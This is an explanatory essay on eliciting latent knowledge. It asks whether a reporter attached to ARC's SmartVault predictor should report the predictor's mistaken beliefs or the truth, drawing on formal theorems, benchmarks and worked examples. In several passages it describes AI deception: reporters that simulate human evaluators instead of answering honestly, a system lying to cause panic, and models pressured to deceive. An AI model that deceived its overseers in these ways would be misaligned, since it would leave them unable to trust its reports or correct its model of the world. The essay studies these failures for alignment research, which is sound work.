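# Why eliciting latent knowledge must report a predictor's mistaken beliefs

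## What are a predictor, a reporter and a mistaken belief?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it believes, including about matters that the people asking cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on keeping powerful AI systems in line with what people want, described the problem under that name in December 2021. "Latent" means hidden from the questioner. For example, whether the sun shone yesterday is latent for someone who has only the readings of a rain gauge and a thermometer. A model trained on a lot of data may track such things better than its developers do, and its ordinary output need not reveal them.

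The usual explanation of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) assumes a system that has the facts right but doesn't report them, though systems also get facts wrong. If the aim is to learn how the system represents the world, a good report has to include the system's errors, and it is surprisingly hard to say what makes something inside a machine an error.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and has a vast array of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but could never operate all the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system operates them.

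The core of that system is the predictor, a trained model that takes in the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might perform, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and picks one whose forecast looks good to a human, or in practice to another model that has learned to predict human ratings. Most of the action sequences are too intricate for a person to follow, so the person judges only the forecast footage.

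The camera can show a diamond on its pedestal either because a plan protected the diamond or because a plan failed to protect it and fed the camera a false picture. Nothing in the search favors the first kind of plan over the second. Extra cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan could fool those too.

Their remedy is a reporter, a second output attached to the predictor that answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The reporter shares the part of the predictor's computation that works out what is going on. Developers can train it on easy scenes, where a weak AI runs the vault and people are sure what happened, and hope that it still answers well in scenes that nobody can judge. But more than one kind of reporter does well on the easy scenes.

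### Two ways to answer, and a third

To pin down "what is going on", Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. This is a diagram of variables with probabilities attached. Each node stands for one variable ("Is the diamond in the room?", "What is the voltage on this wire?"), and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Every node has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values once the values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it, are fixed. Multiplying these together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs. In the notation of Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, where Pa stands for a node's parents:

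Pr(V₁ = v₁, …, Vₙ = vₙ) = ∏ᵢ Pr(Vᵢ = vᵢ | Paᵢ)

Inference means fixing the nodes that one has observed and working out the probabilities of the rest.

A small net with invented figures shows the procedure. Before looking at the footage, the predictor assigns probability 0.90 to the diamond being in the vault and 0.10 to it being gone. If the diamond is there, the camera certainly shows a diamond. If it is gone, the camera still shows one with probability 0.28, because a thief may have tampered with it. When the footage shows a diamond, the predictor's probability that the diamond is there becomes 0.90 × 1 divided by (0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.28), which is about 0.97.

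No real neural network is this simple, as Christiano and colleagues concede. But they want a training method that works however the predictor thinks, so a method that fails when the predictor is a Bayes net doesn't meet their goal. The simplification also makes mistaken beliefs easier to discuss, because each of the predictor's beliefs is a probability at a definite place in the net.

The human also has a Bayes net, but with different nodes. The human's node for the diamond's location may have the values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for each point in space that records what occupies it. The direct translator is the reporter that converts the predictor's nodes into the human's and answers from those. Here it would loop over the points to find the diamond, check which of the human's options that location falls under,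 and set the human's node accordingly. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes learning this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

The human simulator uses only the footage, the action sequence and the forecast, and answers with what a person would infer from them. People judge easy scenes correctly, so the human simulator and the direct translator give identical answers there and training cannot distinguish them. If the people labelling the scenes make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

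A third reporter, the truth reporter, gives the true answer whether or not the predictor believes it. It is more a standard for comparison than a design, because a reporter reads the predictor's state and must give the same answer for any two scenes that leave that state the same. No reporter can therefore detect a theft that left no trace in the predictor. Where the predictor's beliefs are correct, a truth reporter and a direct translator give the same answers, so they are easy to confuse.

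### The tampering case and the fooled case

In the tampering case, a thief makes the camera show a diamond and walks off with the real one. Christiano and colleagues argue that if the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because the thief is going to interfere with the camera, then the interference must appear somewhere in the probabilities over its nodes. The human sees only the picture and is deceived. Asked whether the diamond is in the vault, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the same point with a table that pairs one predicted image with two different realities. The human simulator answers "yes" both times, while the direct translator's answer changes with the reality.

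In the fooled case, a thief has swapped the diamond for a replica by a method that the predictor does not model. The footage shows what looks like a diamond. The predictor runs the calculation above, which has terms for a diamond that is present and for a missing diamond with a doctored camera, but none for a replica. So the predictor gives a probability of 0.97 to "diamond in vault" even though the diamond is gone.

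Christiano and colleagues also discuss convincing fakes, but in their version the predictor forecasts the picture of a diamond because it has worked out that a fake will be there. This case differs because the swap is missing from the predictor's model. Training does little to correct the mistake, since it scores forecasts of footage and a good replica looks just like a diamond on camera. The predictor can therefore keep making excellent forecasts based on a false belief.

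The two cases divide the reporters differently. In both, the diamond is gone and each reporter is asked, "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| Reporter | Tampering case | Fooled case |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | No | Yes |
| Human simulator | Yes | Yes |
| Truth reporter | No | No |

ELK is usually explained with the tampering case, where the direct translator also gives the true answer, so the example can't show whether one wanted the predictor's opinion or the truth. The fooled case separates the two, because there the direct translator does its job by giving a false answer. Christiano and colleagues mention this possibility only briefly, while discussing a scheme in which a trusted person operates the vault and labels the results. They note that the operator may sometimes think of a trick that fools even the AI, and that the direct translator would then be penalized for a wrong answer.

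### What makes the predictor mistaken

The "yes" in the direct translator's row depends on the assumption that the node with 0.97 on it means "the diamond is in the vault". Philosophers have terms for this kind of meaning, which a car's fuel gauge can illustrate. The position of the needle is a vehicle, the physical state that carries a message about something else. Its content is what it represents about the world, and so the condition under which it is true. When the needle is at the halfway mark, the content is that the tank is half full. If the needle sticks there when the tank is empty, the result is misrepresentation, which means that the state occurs but its content is false. The needle's position still means "half full", not "half full or stuck", because the people who built the gauge decided what its positions mean.

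Training shaped the predictor's internal states, and no designer specified what each one stands for. Calling the predictor mistaken in the fooled case therefore requires a content assignment, a rule that gives each internal state its content, and the rule must give the predictor's state in that case the content "diamond in vault". A rule that ties content to causes might instead give it the content "diamond or convincing replica" (the disjunction problem). The state would then be true, and there would be no mistake to report.

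A direct translator also needs such a rule, because it must settle what a state means before translating it. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that they have no precise way to specify the translating functions, or even to explain why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that one real correspondence links the predictor's net to reality, another links reality to the human's net, and direct translation composes the two. This seems harmless in the tampering case, but in the fooled case the real object that the predictor's node corresponds to is a replica, so it is not obvious what translating by way of reality should produce.

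With the diamond gone, the predictor's best guess is false, but its probability of 0.97 is not false for that reason alone. A well-calibrated predictor that assigns 0.97 should be wrong about three times in a hundred. Friedl and colleagues define honesty in terms of best guesses to handle this kind of situation. An answer is honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the system's own model of the world, given what the system observes. At 0.97, the honest answer to the question about the diamond is "yes". They note that the question could also be a request for the system's credence, and then an honest reply would be "0.97". Both replies report the predictor's view, even though that view is badly off.

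### Honest answers, truthful answers and the word "knowledge"

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as honest if, for every statement S, it states S only if it believes S. The system is truthful if it states S only if S is true, and undeluded if it believes S only if S is true. A system that is honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, while one that is honest and deluded, as in the fooled case, will sincerely tell people false things. Later work makes the same distinction. According to *Representation Engineering* (2023), an honest model must believe what it asserts, whether or not it is correct. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes dishonesty from incompetence, which it defines as stating a falsehood that the system assesses to be true.

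Friedl and colleagues illustrate honest error with two football referees. One has an accurate picture of the world but too little information. He trusts his linesmen, who are right 99% of the time, and passes on a call that happens to be wrong. The other has linesmen who are never wrong, but he overrules a correct call because he mistakenly believes they take bribes. Both referees are honest, even though their calls are not truthful. The predictor in the fooled case has a faulty picture of the world because its model leaves out the thief's method. It may also have too little information, since the footage may contain nothing that would give the replica away. The formal theory does not fully cover this predictor, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the system's model contains the same variables as the world, and a predictor with no variable for the swap breaks that assumption. Their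 definition of an honest answer still applies to it, as long as it has a variable for the diamond.

"Belief" here has a modest sense. Evans and colleagues take no strong position on how to ascribe beliefs to machines, but they expect good ascriptions to predict what a system does where it acts competently and to correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour. There must be some fact about what the predictor takes to be true, though the predictor need not be conscious. For existing systems, it is sometimes doubtful that there is such a fact. The *Singapore Consensus* calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true.

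The name "eliciting latent knowledge" is also misleading, because people can believe something false but cannot know it. In the fooled case, the predictor does not know that the diamond is in the vault, since that is false, and it does not know that the diamond is gone, since it gives that a probability of only 0.03. If "knowledge" is taken literally, there is nothing to elicit about where the diamond is. ARC has only informal criteria for when a model counts as knowing something, and often puts the word in quotation marks.

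Friedl and colleagues instead define the problem as finding a training strategy that produces a capable system which honestly reports its beliefs. Under that definition, the fooled case is part of ELK, and "yes" is the right report. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), by contrast, assumes that the AI is knowledgeable but untrusted, and looks for patterns in the model's internal activity that robustly point to the truth. By that standard, a method that returned "yes" in the fooled case would have failed.

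## Why ask what the predictor believes and not what is true?

A yes/no question has a true answer, an answer the predictor believes, and an answer believed by a person who watches the same footage. Each can be "yes" or "no", which makes eight combinations. Here they are for the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| What happened | Truth | Predictor believes | Human judges | Truth reporter | Direct translator | Human simulator |
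|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bad lighting makes the person think the diamond is gone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The predictor infers a theft that never happened | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The predictor and the person both infer a theft that never happened | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| A replica deceives both (the fooled case) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
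| A replica deceives the predictor, but the person notices a flaw in it | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| A thief doctors the camera and only the predictor registers it (the tampering case) | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The last three columns repeat the three before them, because each reporter copies one of them. The truth reporter and the direct translator disagree only in the four rows where the predictor is wrong. They agree in the other rows, whatever the person thinks. So asking for truth instead of belief changes the answer only when the predictor is mistaken.

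Besides the tampering case, the human simulator and the direct translator disagree when a person notices a flaw in a replica that the predictor accepts as real. In this case, which causes trouble in training, the human simulator gives the true answer and the direct translator gives a false one.

The table lists kinds of case but not how often each occurs. A good predictor may be wrong on only a few questions in ten thousand, and one might hope that a strong enough predictor would never be wrong. If so, the distinction between truth and belief would not matter in practice.

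### When is an honest answer also true?

Friedl and colleagues worked out conditions under which that hope is justified. They describe an environment with a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with extra nodes for the system's decisions and for the score, or utility, it receives. An arrow from a variable to a decision node means the system observes that variable before deciding. In their main example, an AI weather reporter sees measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining. Its answer is the decision. Sunshine influences the measurements, but neither the AI nor its developers observe it directly.

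The true model, M*, records how the environment really works. The subjective model, Mᴬ, records how the system believes it works. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y really has that value. It is honest if it is the system's best guess, which in this notation means:

Pr in Mᴬ (Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr in Mᴬ (Y = ŷ | observations), for every possible value ŷ

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system is never mistaken about its own observations. This assumption fits the fooled case, where the predictor registers the footage correctly but draws the wrong conclusion.

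Their Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which a system's best guesses about Y are always correct, so that the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones:

- The system has enough information. For every observation that can occur, M* has to single out one value of Y as the most likely, and that value has to be the true one with probability 1.
- The system is capable enough. Its regret, meaning the expected score it loses compared with the best possible policy, has to stay under a certain bound across a wide range of changes to the environment.
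- The task depends on the world, in the sense that some change in the environment changes which policy is best ("domain dependence").
- The system's answer doesn't influence any of the things that its score depends on (an "unmediated" task).

Even then the theorem covers "almost all" such environments, and only observations that have a positive probability.

The proof builds on an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, who also co-wrote this paper. They showed that a system which performs almost optimally under all these changes must have learned an almost correct causal model, with errors that shrink in proportion to its regret δ. Friedl and colleagues add up the errors over all the variables that influence Y and show that the system gives the true value a probability of at least 1 − Cδ, where C is a constant that depends on the environment. Once Cδ is below one half, the true value has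 a higher probability than any alternative. For example, if C were 10 and the regret were 0.04, the true value would have a probability of at least 0.6.

In the fooled case, the footage doesn't contain enough information for even someone with the true model to be certain what was on the pedestal, so more capability doesn't help. The theorem also requires a score that depends on the world in a suitable way, but the predictor's score depends only on the footage.

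The SmartVault also fits badly with the condition that answers have no side effects. The owner will accept or reject a plan based on the reporter's answer, and that decision determines whether the diamond gets stolen. Friedl and colleagues mention a partial extension of the underlying result to such tasks.

The theorem makes belief a more attractive target, because a strong system's honest answers will be true when it has the information it needs. But the theorem doesn't show that mistaken beliefs disappear as systems get stronger.

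The theory also takes the content of beliefs as given. Every variable has a unique name, a question is one of those names, and the variable that the system calls "diamond in vault" is assumed to be the same variable in M* and Mᴬ. If the two models disagree about its value, the system must be mistaken. For a trained network, this assumes away the disjunction problem. Friedl and colleagues list shared variables and unambiguous questions among their limitations, and they concede that it may be hard even to define ELK for an AI whose concepts differ a lot from ours.

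### What a report of belief is good for

A system can't always report the truth, since a replica may leave no trace in the predictor's state, but it can always report its best guess, however little it knows. This is why Friedl and colleagues write that "honesty is always attainable". Christiano and colleagues similarly count an answer as a failure only if the model "knows" that it is worse than some alternative.

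A reporter can't always attain the plain truth, which is a reason not to demand it, but this doesn't show that we should ask for the predictor's beliefs instead. Someone who wants the truth can ask for the answer that the predictor's state best supports. A reporter can attain that too, and it may differ from what the predictor believes.

A better reason is that beliefs explain what a system does. The vault's search chose its plan because the forecast footage looked good, and in the fooled case the footage looked good because the predictor believed the diamond was safe. A "yes" from the reporter gives the owner this explanation. A "no" would be true, but an owner who took it for the predictor's view would conclude that the forecast had included the theft, and that the search had chosen a plan that loses the diamond and fakes the footage. The owner would then try to repair the search, when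 the fault is in the predictor's model of the world.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical AI system that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The system may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat questions as a burden on the patient, and the two faults need different fixes. A report of the system's belief would help a developer tell which fault it has.

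They also devised a test of whether the probability a model reports is the belief behind its decisions. They ask a language model for the probability that a patient has some condition, and in a separate conversation they ask it to choose an action. If the reported probability reflects everything the model takes into account about the patient's condition, then among patients with the same reported probability, the chosen action should give no further information about who is ill.

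Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of pneumonia for each of 200 patients and orders a scan for 100 of them. If 45 of the scanned patients and 15 of the others have pneumonia, the reports are perfectly calibrated, because 60 of the 200 are ill. But the scan orders contain information about who is ill that the reports left out. Yamin and colleagues also require actions to shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises, because a random number would pass the first test if the model's choices were also random and unrelated to it.

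In tasks from four medical settings, Yamin and colleagues found that models' actions revealed information missing from their reports, but that the gap was small for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) supports this with a different method, inferring a model's underlying belief about each case from many of its responses. For the best models, a single stated probability recovers over 90% of the predictive performance of that inferred belief, but for weak models it is a much poorer summary. So it makes sense to talk about beliefs that guide a model's behavior, at least for strong models. However, Yamin and colleagues used stylized tasks, and a model whose reports match its actions there might still hide its beliefs where it gains from doing so.

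A report of belief is also easier to combine with other evidence. Suppose a jeweller visits the vault and says the diamond is gone, which she would say with probability 0.99 if it were gone and 0.001 if it were there. Her statement is therefore 990 times as likely if the diamond is gone. The predictor's 0.97 amounts to odds of about 32 to 1 that the diamond is there. Dividing 990 by 32 gives odds of about 31 to 1 that it is gone, so the owner should put the chance that it is there at about 3%.

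That calculation is valid only if the jeweller and the predictor make their mistakes independently. If the reporter is a direct translator, the owner knows that the 0.97 came from the predictor. But if the reporter has partly learned to imitate human judgement, the 0.97 may already reflect the opinion of people like the jeweller, in which case the owner would count that opinion twice.

This benefit is limited because, for most questions ELK is meant for, nobody has other evidence. But if an occasional inspection shows that the predictor was confidently wrong about a replica, that casts doubt on every other forecast that depends on telling diamonds from replicas.

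Finally, knowing what a predictor believes lets us distinguish error from deception. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests language models with a neutral prompt that elicits the model's belief about a fact and a second prompt that pressures it to deceive about the same fact. Comparing the statement made under pressure with the belief measures honesty, and comparing the belief with the facts measures accuracy. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, so a single score for true answers would not distinguish them. *Representation Engineering* raises the possibility that larger models are less honest, although their greater capability might make their beliefs more accurate.

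*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) sorts statements by whether they are honest and whether they are true. It calls an honest but false statement an "erroneous truth" and a dishonest but true statement an "erroneous lie". Suppose a system believes that the diamond is in the vault but tells the owner it is gone, to cause a panic. If a thief has already swapped the diamond for a replica, the system's statement is true by accident. Anyone who scores answers against the facts will prefer this lie to the honest answer that the diamond is in the vault.

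A third possibility is that the system has no belief on the matter. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that when a common language model gets a general knowledge question wrong, it has more likely made something up than learned something false. (The classification of speech acts omits this case, because it treats any statement the speaker's beliefs don't support as one the speaker thinks is false.) The three faults have different remedies. A mistaken predictor needs better data or sensors, a deceptive reporter needs different training, and a system without a belief should report that it has none.

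### What true labels do to a direct translator

Training a reporter on true answers can penalize it for reporting the predictor's beliefs, even when those beliefs are the target. Suppose developers train a reporter on 10,000 questions whose labels are all true, and the predictor is wrong on 20 of them. A direct translator always reports the predictor's view, so it is penalized on those 20 questions, while a human simulator that matches the labels is never penalized.

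Twenty losses in 10,000 is an average loss of only 0.002, but it can decide which reporter training selects. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a penalty to the training loss in order to favor the direct translator, for instance a penalty on complexity or on computation time. If R is the size of that penalty for a given reporter and λ is its weight, training prefers the direct translator only when

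λ × (R of the human simulator − R of the direct translator) > 0.002

Any positive difference in penalty would be enough if the predictor made no mistakes, but if it makes 20, the penalty must first make up for the losses that the direct translator incurs by accurately reporting the predictor's mistaken beliefs.

The 20 losses don't always help the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues describe a human simulator for the scheme in which a trusted operator labels the results. It draws the best conclusions it can from the forecast footage using human concepts. They argue that it misses the operator's trick only when the predictor misses it too, and then both reporters give the wrong answer. So the human simulator gains an advantage only if the labeller correctly interprets something in the footage that the predictor doesn't, such as a visible flaw in the replica.

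Friedl and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that rewarding true answers encourages honesty. They return to the football referee who trusts his linesmen, and suppose that an infallible video review checks his calls after the match and he gets a reward for each correct one. He maximizes his expected reward by always making the call he thinks is most likely to be correct, so he is honest even when he is wrong.

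The two results are compatible. The referee has only his own beliefs to go on, so he can't know which of his calls are wrong. But gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its loss, works from the labels, so it can find a reporter that departs from the predictor's beliefs exactly where they are false. If training also changes the predictor, the true labels may correct some of its mistakes. That is good, but it doesn't teach the reporter to pass on the mistakes that remain.

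A true label on a question that the predictor gets wrong affects the direct translator in the same way as a labelling error. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, it can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Here the rate is 20 in 10,000. They suggest several ways to deal with bad labels, such as counting a loss only when a person is confident that the answer is wrong, having an AI point out how the person might be mistaken, and rechecking or removing examples with an unusually large influence on the result.

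Most of these remedies don't work here because the labels are correct. The person is confident in them, and a recheck will confirm them. Removing the 20 questions would make the two reporters tie again, but anyone who could identify those questions by comparing the labels with the predictor's beliefs would already have a direct translator. A method that looks only for influential examples might find some of the questions.

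Wrong labels cause a different problem. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally in training will simulate the evaluator instead of answering honestly (Theorem 5.1). Random mistakes need not have this effect. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't discriminate between equally capable systems may still produce one that simulates the evaluator (Theorem 5.2). These results make it unlikely that better labels alone will produce a direct translator.

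### The case for asking for the truth

The owner of the vault wants to know where the diamond is, and may not care what the predictor thinks. Similarly, Evans and colleagues prefer standards of truthfulness to standards of honesty for AI systems that talk to the public, partly because honesty is hard to check. A developer could evade an honesty rule by building a system so opaque that the word "belief" barely applied to it. They also point out that a company spokesperson may sincerely repeat something her colleagues know is false. A complicated AI system could mislead people in the same way without any part of it contradicting its own beliefs.

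Their most troubling objection is that a system can satisfy an honesty rule by coming to believe the falsehood. Training might encourage this by accident if it rewarded both honesty and a convenient false statement, and a developer could also cause it deliberately. In the SmartVault, if developers train the predictor and the reporter together and reward reassuring answers, the predictor may drift towards believing that the diamond is safe. Usually a false belief would make its forecasts worse, which limits the drift. But mistaking a perfect replica for the diamond doesn't make its forecasts less accurate, so nothing limits the drift in that case.

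These are good reasons not to make honesty the only requirement, but they don't make a report of belief less useful to a developer. Evans and colleagues expect that people who want truthful AI will benefit from understanding honesty. Their own standard also depends on the information a system had, because it penalizes "negligent" falsehoods, which the system could feasibly have recognized as too likely to be false given that information and the ability of contemporary AI. The predictor would not be negligent if a replica left no trace, so anyone applying the standard has to find out whether there was one.

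The other strong argument for aiming at truth is that a predictor's state can contain information about the diamond that the predictor doesn't use to decide whether the diamond is there. Suppose a replica is on the pedestal, and it glints slightly less than a real diamond. The predictor records the glint to forecast the next frames, but nothing in its model connects the glint with what is on the pedestal.

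Now suppose that the predictor takes all 10,000 training scenes to show the diamond and that the 20 mistakes are replicas. If 19 of the replicas have a dull glint and only one of the 9,980 real diamonds does, a dull glint means a replica 95% of the time. A reporter trained on true labels can learn this and correct 19 of the predictor's 20 mistakes. (These figures are also invented.)

In the notation of Friedl and colleagues, with S for the predictor's internal state, the two reporters are after different quantities:

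- The best reporter trained on true labels gives the value of Y that has the highest probability in M*, given S.
- The direct translator gives the value of Y that has the highest probability in Mᴬ, given what the predictor observes.

Neither is a perfect truth reporter, because S may not settle the answer. They agree only when the predictor makes good use of its information. If a probe (a small model trained to read answers off a network's internal activity) outperforms the network's own answers, the reason may be that the network isn't using its information well.

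If the vault raised the alarm or changed its plans whenever the glint was dull, that would be a reason to say that the predictor in some sense believes a dull stone is a replica. Yamin and colleagues treat belief as whatever part of a system's decision-making carries information about the state of the world. In this example the alarm and the plans stay the same, so it is more natural to say that the predictor has the information but not the belief. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because the glint does affect the forecast footage, and one has to decide which uses of the information count.

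A reporter that extracts this kind of information is useful, and an owner who cares only about the diamond might reasonably prefer it. But it differs from a direct translator, and people do confuse the two. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for instance, introduces ELK by describing internal features that "track ground truth", and then describes the direct translator as reporting what the model internally represents. In the example with the dull glint, the feature that tracks the truth supports "no", while the predictor believes the answer is "yes". Yamin and colleagues give a related warning that training probes on labels brings in outside information, which makes the probes hard to interpret as readings of a model's own beliefs.

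Confusing the two instruments causes practical problems. A developer who hears "no" and takes it as the predictor's belief will think the predictor can recognize replicas, and the search will keep choosing plans with a predictor that can't. Someone who tests candidate reporters against the facts will also reject a direct translator for correctly reporting the predictor's mistaken belief.

The reporter trained on labels is also limited by what the labellers knew. It learned about the dull glint from replicas that somebody had caught, so it will miss a replica with a better finish. When a theft relies on methods that no person understands, there are no true labels to learn from, and nothing in the training makes the reporter's answers match what the predictor has worked out. ELK is mainly meant for such thefts, and a direct translator would still report whatever the predictor had noticed about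 them.

With both instruments, the owner could compare their answers. If the direct translator answers "yes" and the reporter trained on labels answers "no", the predictor has probably detected a sign of the theft without using it. The developers would then know to look for that sign and train the predictor to treat it as evidence of theft.

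## What does the original problem statement require when the predictor is wrong?

Christiano and colleagues describe the direct translator, but their definition of a solution doesn't mention translation. The definition starts with a model, a loss function that scores its outputs, and a procedure that trains it to reduce the loss. In the SmartVault, these are the predictor and its training on footage. A solution consists of a modified model that does the same job and can then answer a question in ordinary language, and a training procedure that needs about as much computation as the original. The modified model must take about as long to run as the original and, when it isn't asked a question, forecast about as well. When it is asked one, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer.

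This condition rules out some answers but doesn't determine which one to give. A model can satisfy it with a false answer, as long as it doesn't know a better one. So when the predictor is fooled, the requirement depends on what "knows" means. Christiano and colleagues leave the final decision to human judgement, guided by their informal criteria.

The criteria are part of their research method, a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a possible predictor for which that method would produce a bad reporter, and must argue that the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer that contradicts the predictor's latent knowledge. A case that meets all the criteria is strong evidence for the breaker's argument.

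### Signs that a model knows better

Suppose a model gives answer A, and the breaker claims it knew that another answer, A′, was better. Christiano and colleagues look for seven features:

- The question is unambiguously about something in the real world, which they call Z. Its meaning is straightforward in this case and in the relevant training examples.
- A and A′ are very different answers. If they are estimates, the gap is large compared with the uncertainty about the quantity.
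- Z has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words, including in hypothetical cases. It would answer correctly wherever people can work out Z for themselves, if doing so lowered its loss.
- Z matters to the loss. The best output depends on Z, and different outputs would have scored very differently if Z had been different.
- Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with Z, and that correlation is causally responsible for the model's lower loss.
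- On this particular input, the model's outputs score much better in the real world, where A′ is right, than in some counterfactual world where A is the better answer. The same feature of the computation explains the difference.

In the tampering case, suppose the reporter denies that anyone touched the camera. The question is clear, "yes" and "no" mean very different things, people understand what a doctored camera does, and we can assume that the predictor handles language well. The predictor also has a node that tracks whether someone has tampered with the camera, which helps it forecast footage.

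Suppose, for example, that the predictor gave footage of a diamond a probability of 0.95. If its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the camera shows, its loss is about 0.05. Had the thief taken the diamond but left the camera alone, the footage would have shown an empty pedestal, which had a probability of at most 0.05, and the loss would have been at least 3. The forecast succeeded because of the tampering, so the predictor "knew" about the tampering and the reporter's denial of it is a failure.

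The comparison is harder to make for the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" If the false picture is perfect, a world with a real diamond and a working camera would produce the same footage and therefore the same loss. The breaker has to find some detail that differs. For instance, the thief might play a recording in which the shadows never move, and the predictor might forecast motionless shadows. Christiano and colleagues ask only for "some kind of counterfactual" and don't say how to choose it.

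### Applying the criteria to the fooled case

Suppose the predictor is fooled and the reporter answers "yes", so that A is "yes" and A′ is the true answer, "no". The question is as clear as before, because Christiano and colleagues treat a quick swap of the diamond for a fake as a central example of robbery, unlike a slow swap that replaces the diamond's atoms one by one over many years. The predictor's node for the diamond also correlates with real diamonds across ordinary scenes, which improves the predictor's forecasts.

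But the comparison with a counterfactual world fails. If someone put the real diamond back on the pedestal, the camera would show the same picture, and a forecast that gave that picture a probability of 0.95 would have a loss of 0.05 in both worlds. The diamond's absence does not explain the predictor's success. If the replica looked slightly different, the predictor would expect to see a real diamond and would do worse in the real world than in the counterfactual one. So the criteria give no reason to call the "yes" a failure.

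Now suppose the reporter answers "no". To reject this answer, the breaker would have to argue that the model knew "yes" was better, but "yes" can't serve as A′ because A′ has to be the right answer. So "no" also passes, although it contradicts what the predictor believes about the diamond.

Both answers pass because the criteria describe a predictor that has the right answer. Christiano and colleagues often infer such knowledge from a good forecast. For example, they reason that if someone hacks the camera through a software flaw and the predictor correctly forecasts normal footage, the predictor must have identified the flaw. That inference is reasonable when a predictor unaware of the flaw would have made a different forecast. But a predictor that mistakes a good replica for the diamond makes the same forecast as one that has spotted the swap, so the forecast can't be used to tell them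 apart.

The replica with a dull glint is a harder case, because the predictor records the glint without treating it as a sign of a replica. This record correlates with the diamond's absence, and a forecast of a dull stone scores better than it would if a bright diamond were there. It therefore looks as if the predictor "knows" the diamond is gone, even though it assigns a probability of 0.97 to the diamond being there. If so, the direct translator's "yes" would be a failure.

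The requirement that the correlation itself be responsible for the lower loss prevents this conclusion. The predictor would forecast a dull stone just as well if dust had caused the dullness, so the link between dull stones and replicas doesn't reduce its loss. The predictor therefore doesn't know that the diamond is gone if "responsible" is read strictly, though a looser reading would imply that it does.

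Every criterion that mentions the better answer takes it to be the true one, so counting a "no" in the fooled case as a failure would add to the problem statement. One could still argue for that addition, because Christiano and colleagues warn that their criteria are not necessary conditions for knowledge, and the list might omit a reason to count the "no" as a failure. The criteria aren't strictly sufficient either, since they can imagine a case that meets all seven in which the model intuitively didn't know. Their quotation marks around "know" might even extend the word to a predictor that wrongly takes "yes" to be the better answer.

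### What the direct translator reports

The description of the direct translator determines the correct answer when the predictor is fooled, because the translator works out its answer from the predictor's state. Christiano and colleagues say that it fills in the human's Bayes net with what the human "should" believe. What the human "should" believe depends on the predictor's view of the situation. If the predictor mistakes a replica for a diamond, the translator copies that mistake into the human's net.

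They give one example in enough detail to write it as code. It uses John Conway's Game of Life, a simulated world made of a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells die or stay dead.

The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects, such as "gliders" (five-cell objects that move diagonally). The predictor has learned the rules, and its internal state is a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. When it receives new counts, it discards every history that would have produced different counts and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1.

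Suppose someone asks how likely it is that there is a glider at a certain place and time. A glider always has five live cells, and so does a small pattern that never moves, so the counts don't distinguish them while the glider stays inside one block. With invented probabilities, the predictor's state might look like this:

| History | Before the counts | After the counts | Glider at that place and time? |
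|---|---|---|---|
| A glider heading south-east | 0.35 | 0.7 | Yes |
| A glider heading north-east | 0.10 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Five cells that never move (the actual history) | 0.05 | 0.1 | No |
| All histories that the counts rule out | 0.50 | 0 | – |

The direct translator looks up the cell pattern that corresponds to "glider", checks each history for that pattern at the right place and time, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it:

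answer = Σₕ Pr(h | counts) × [1 if h contains the pattern there, otherwise 0] = 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9

There is no glider, but the honest answer is 0.9 because that is the probability the predictor assigns to a glider being present. If the question calls for a best guess, the honest answer in the sense of Friedl and colleagues is "yes", which is false.

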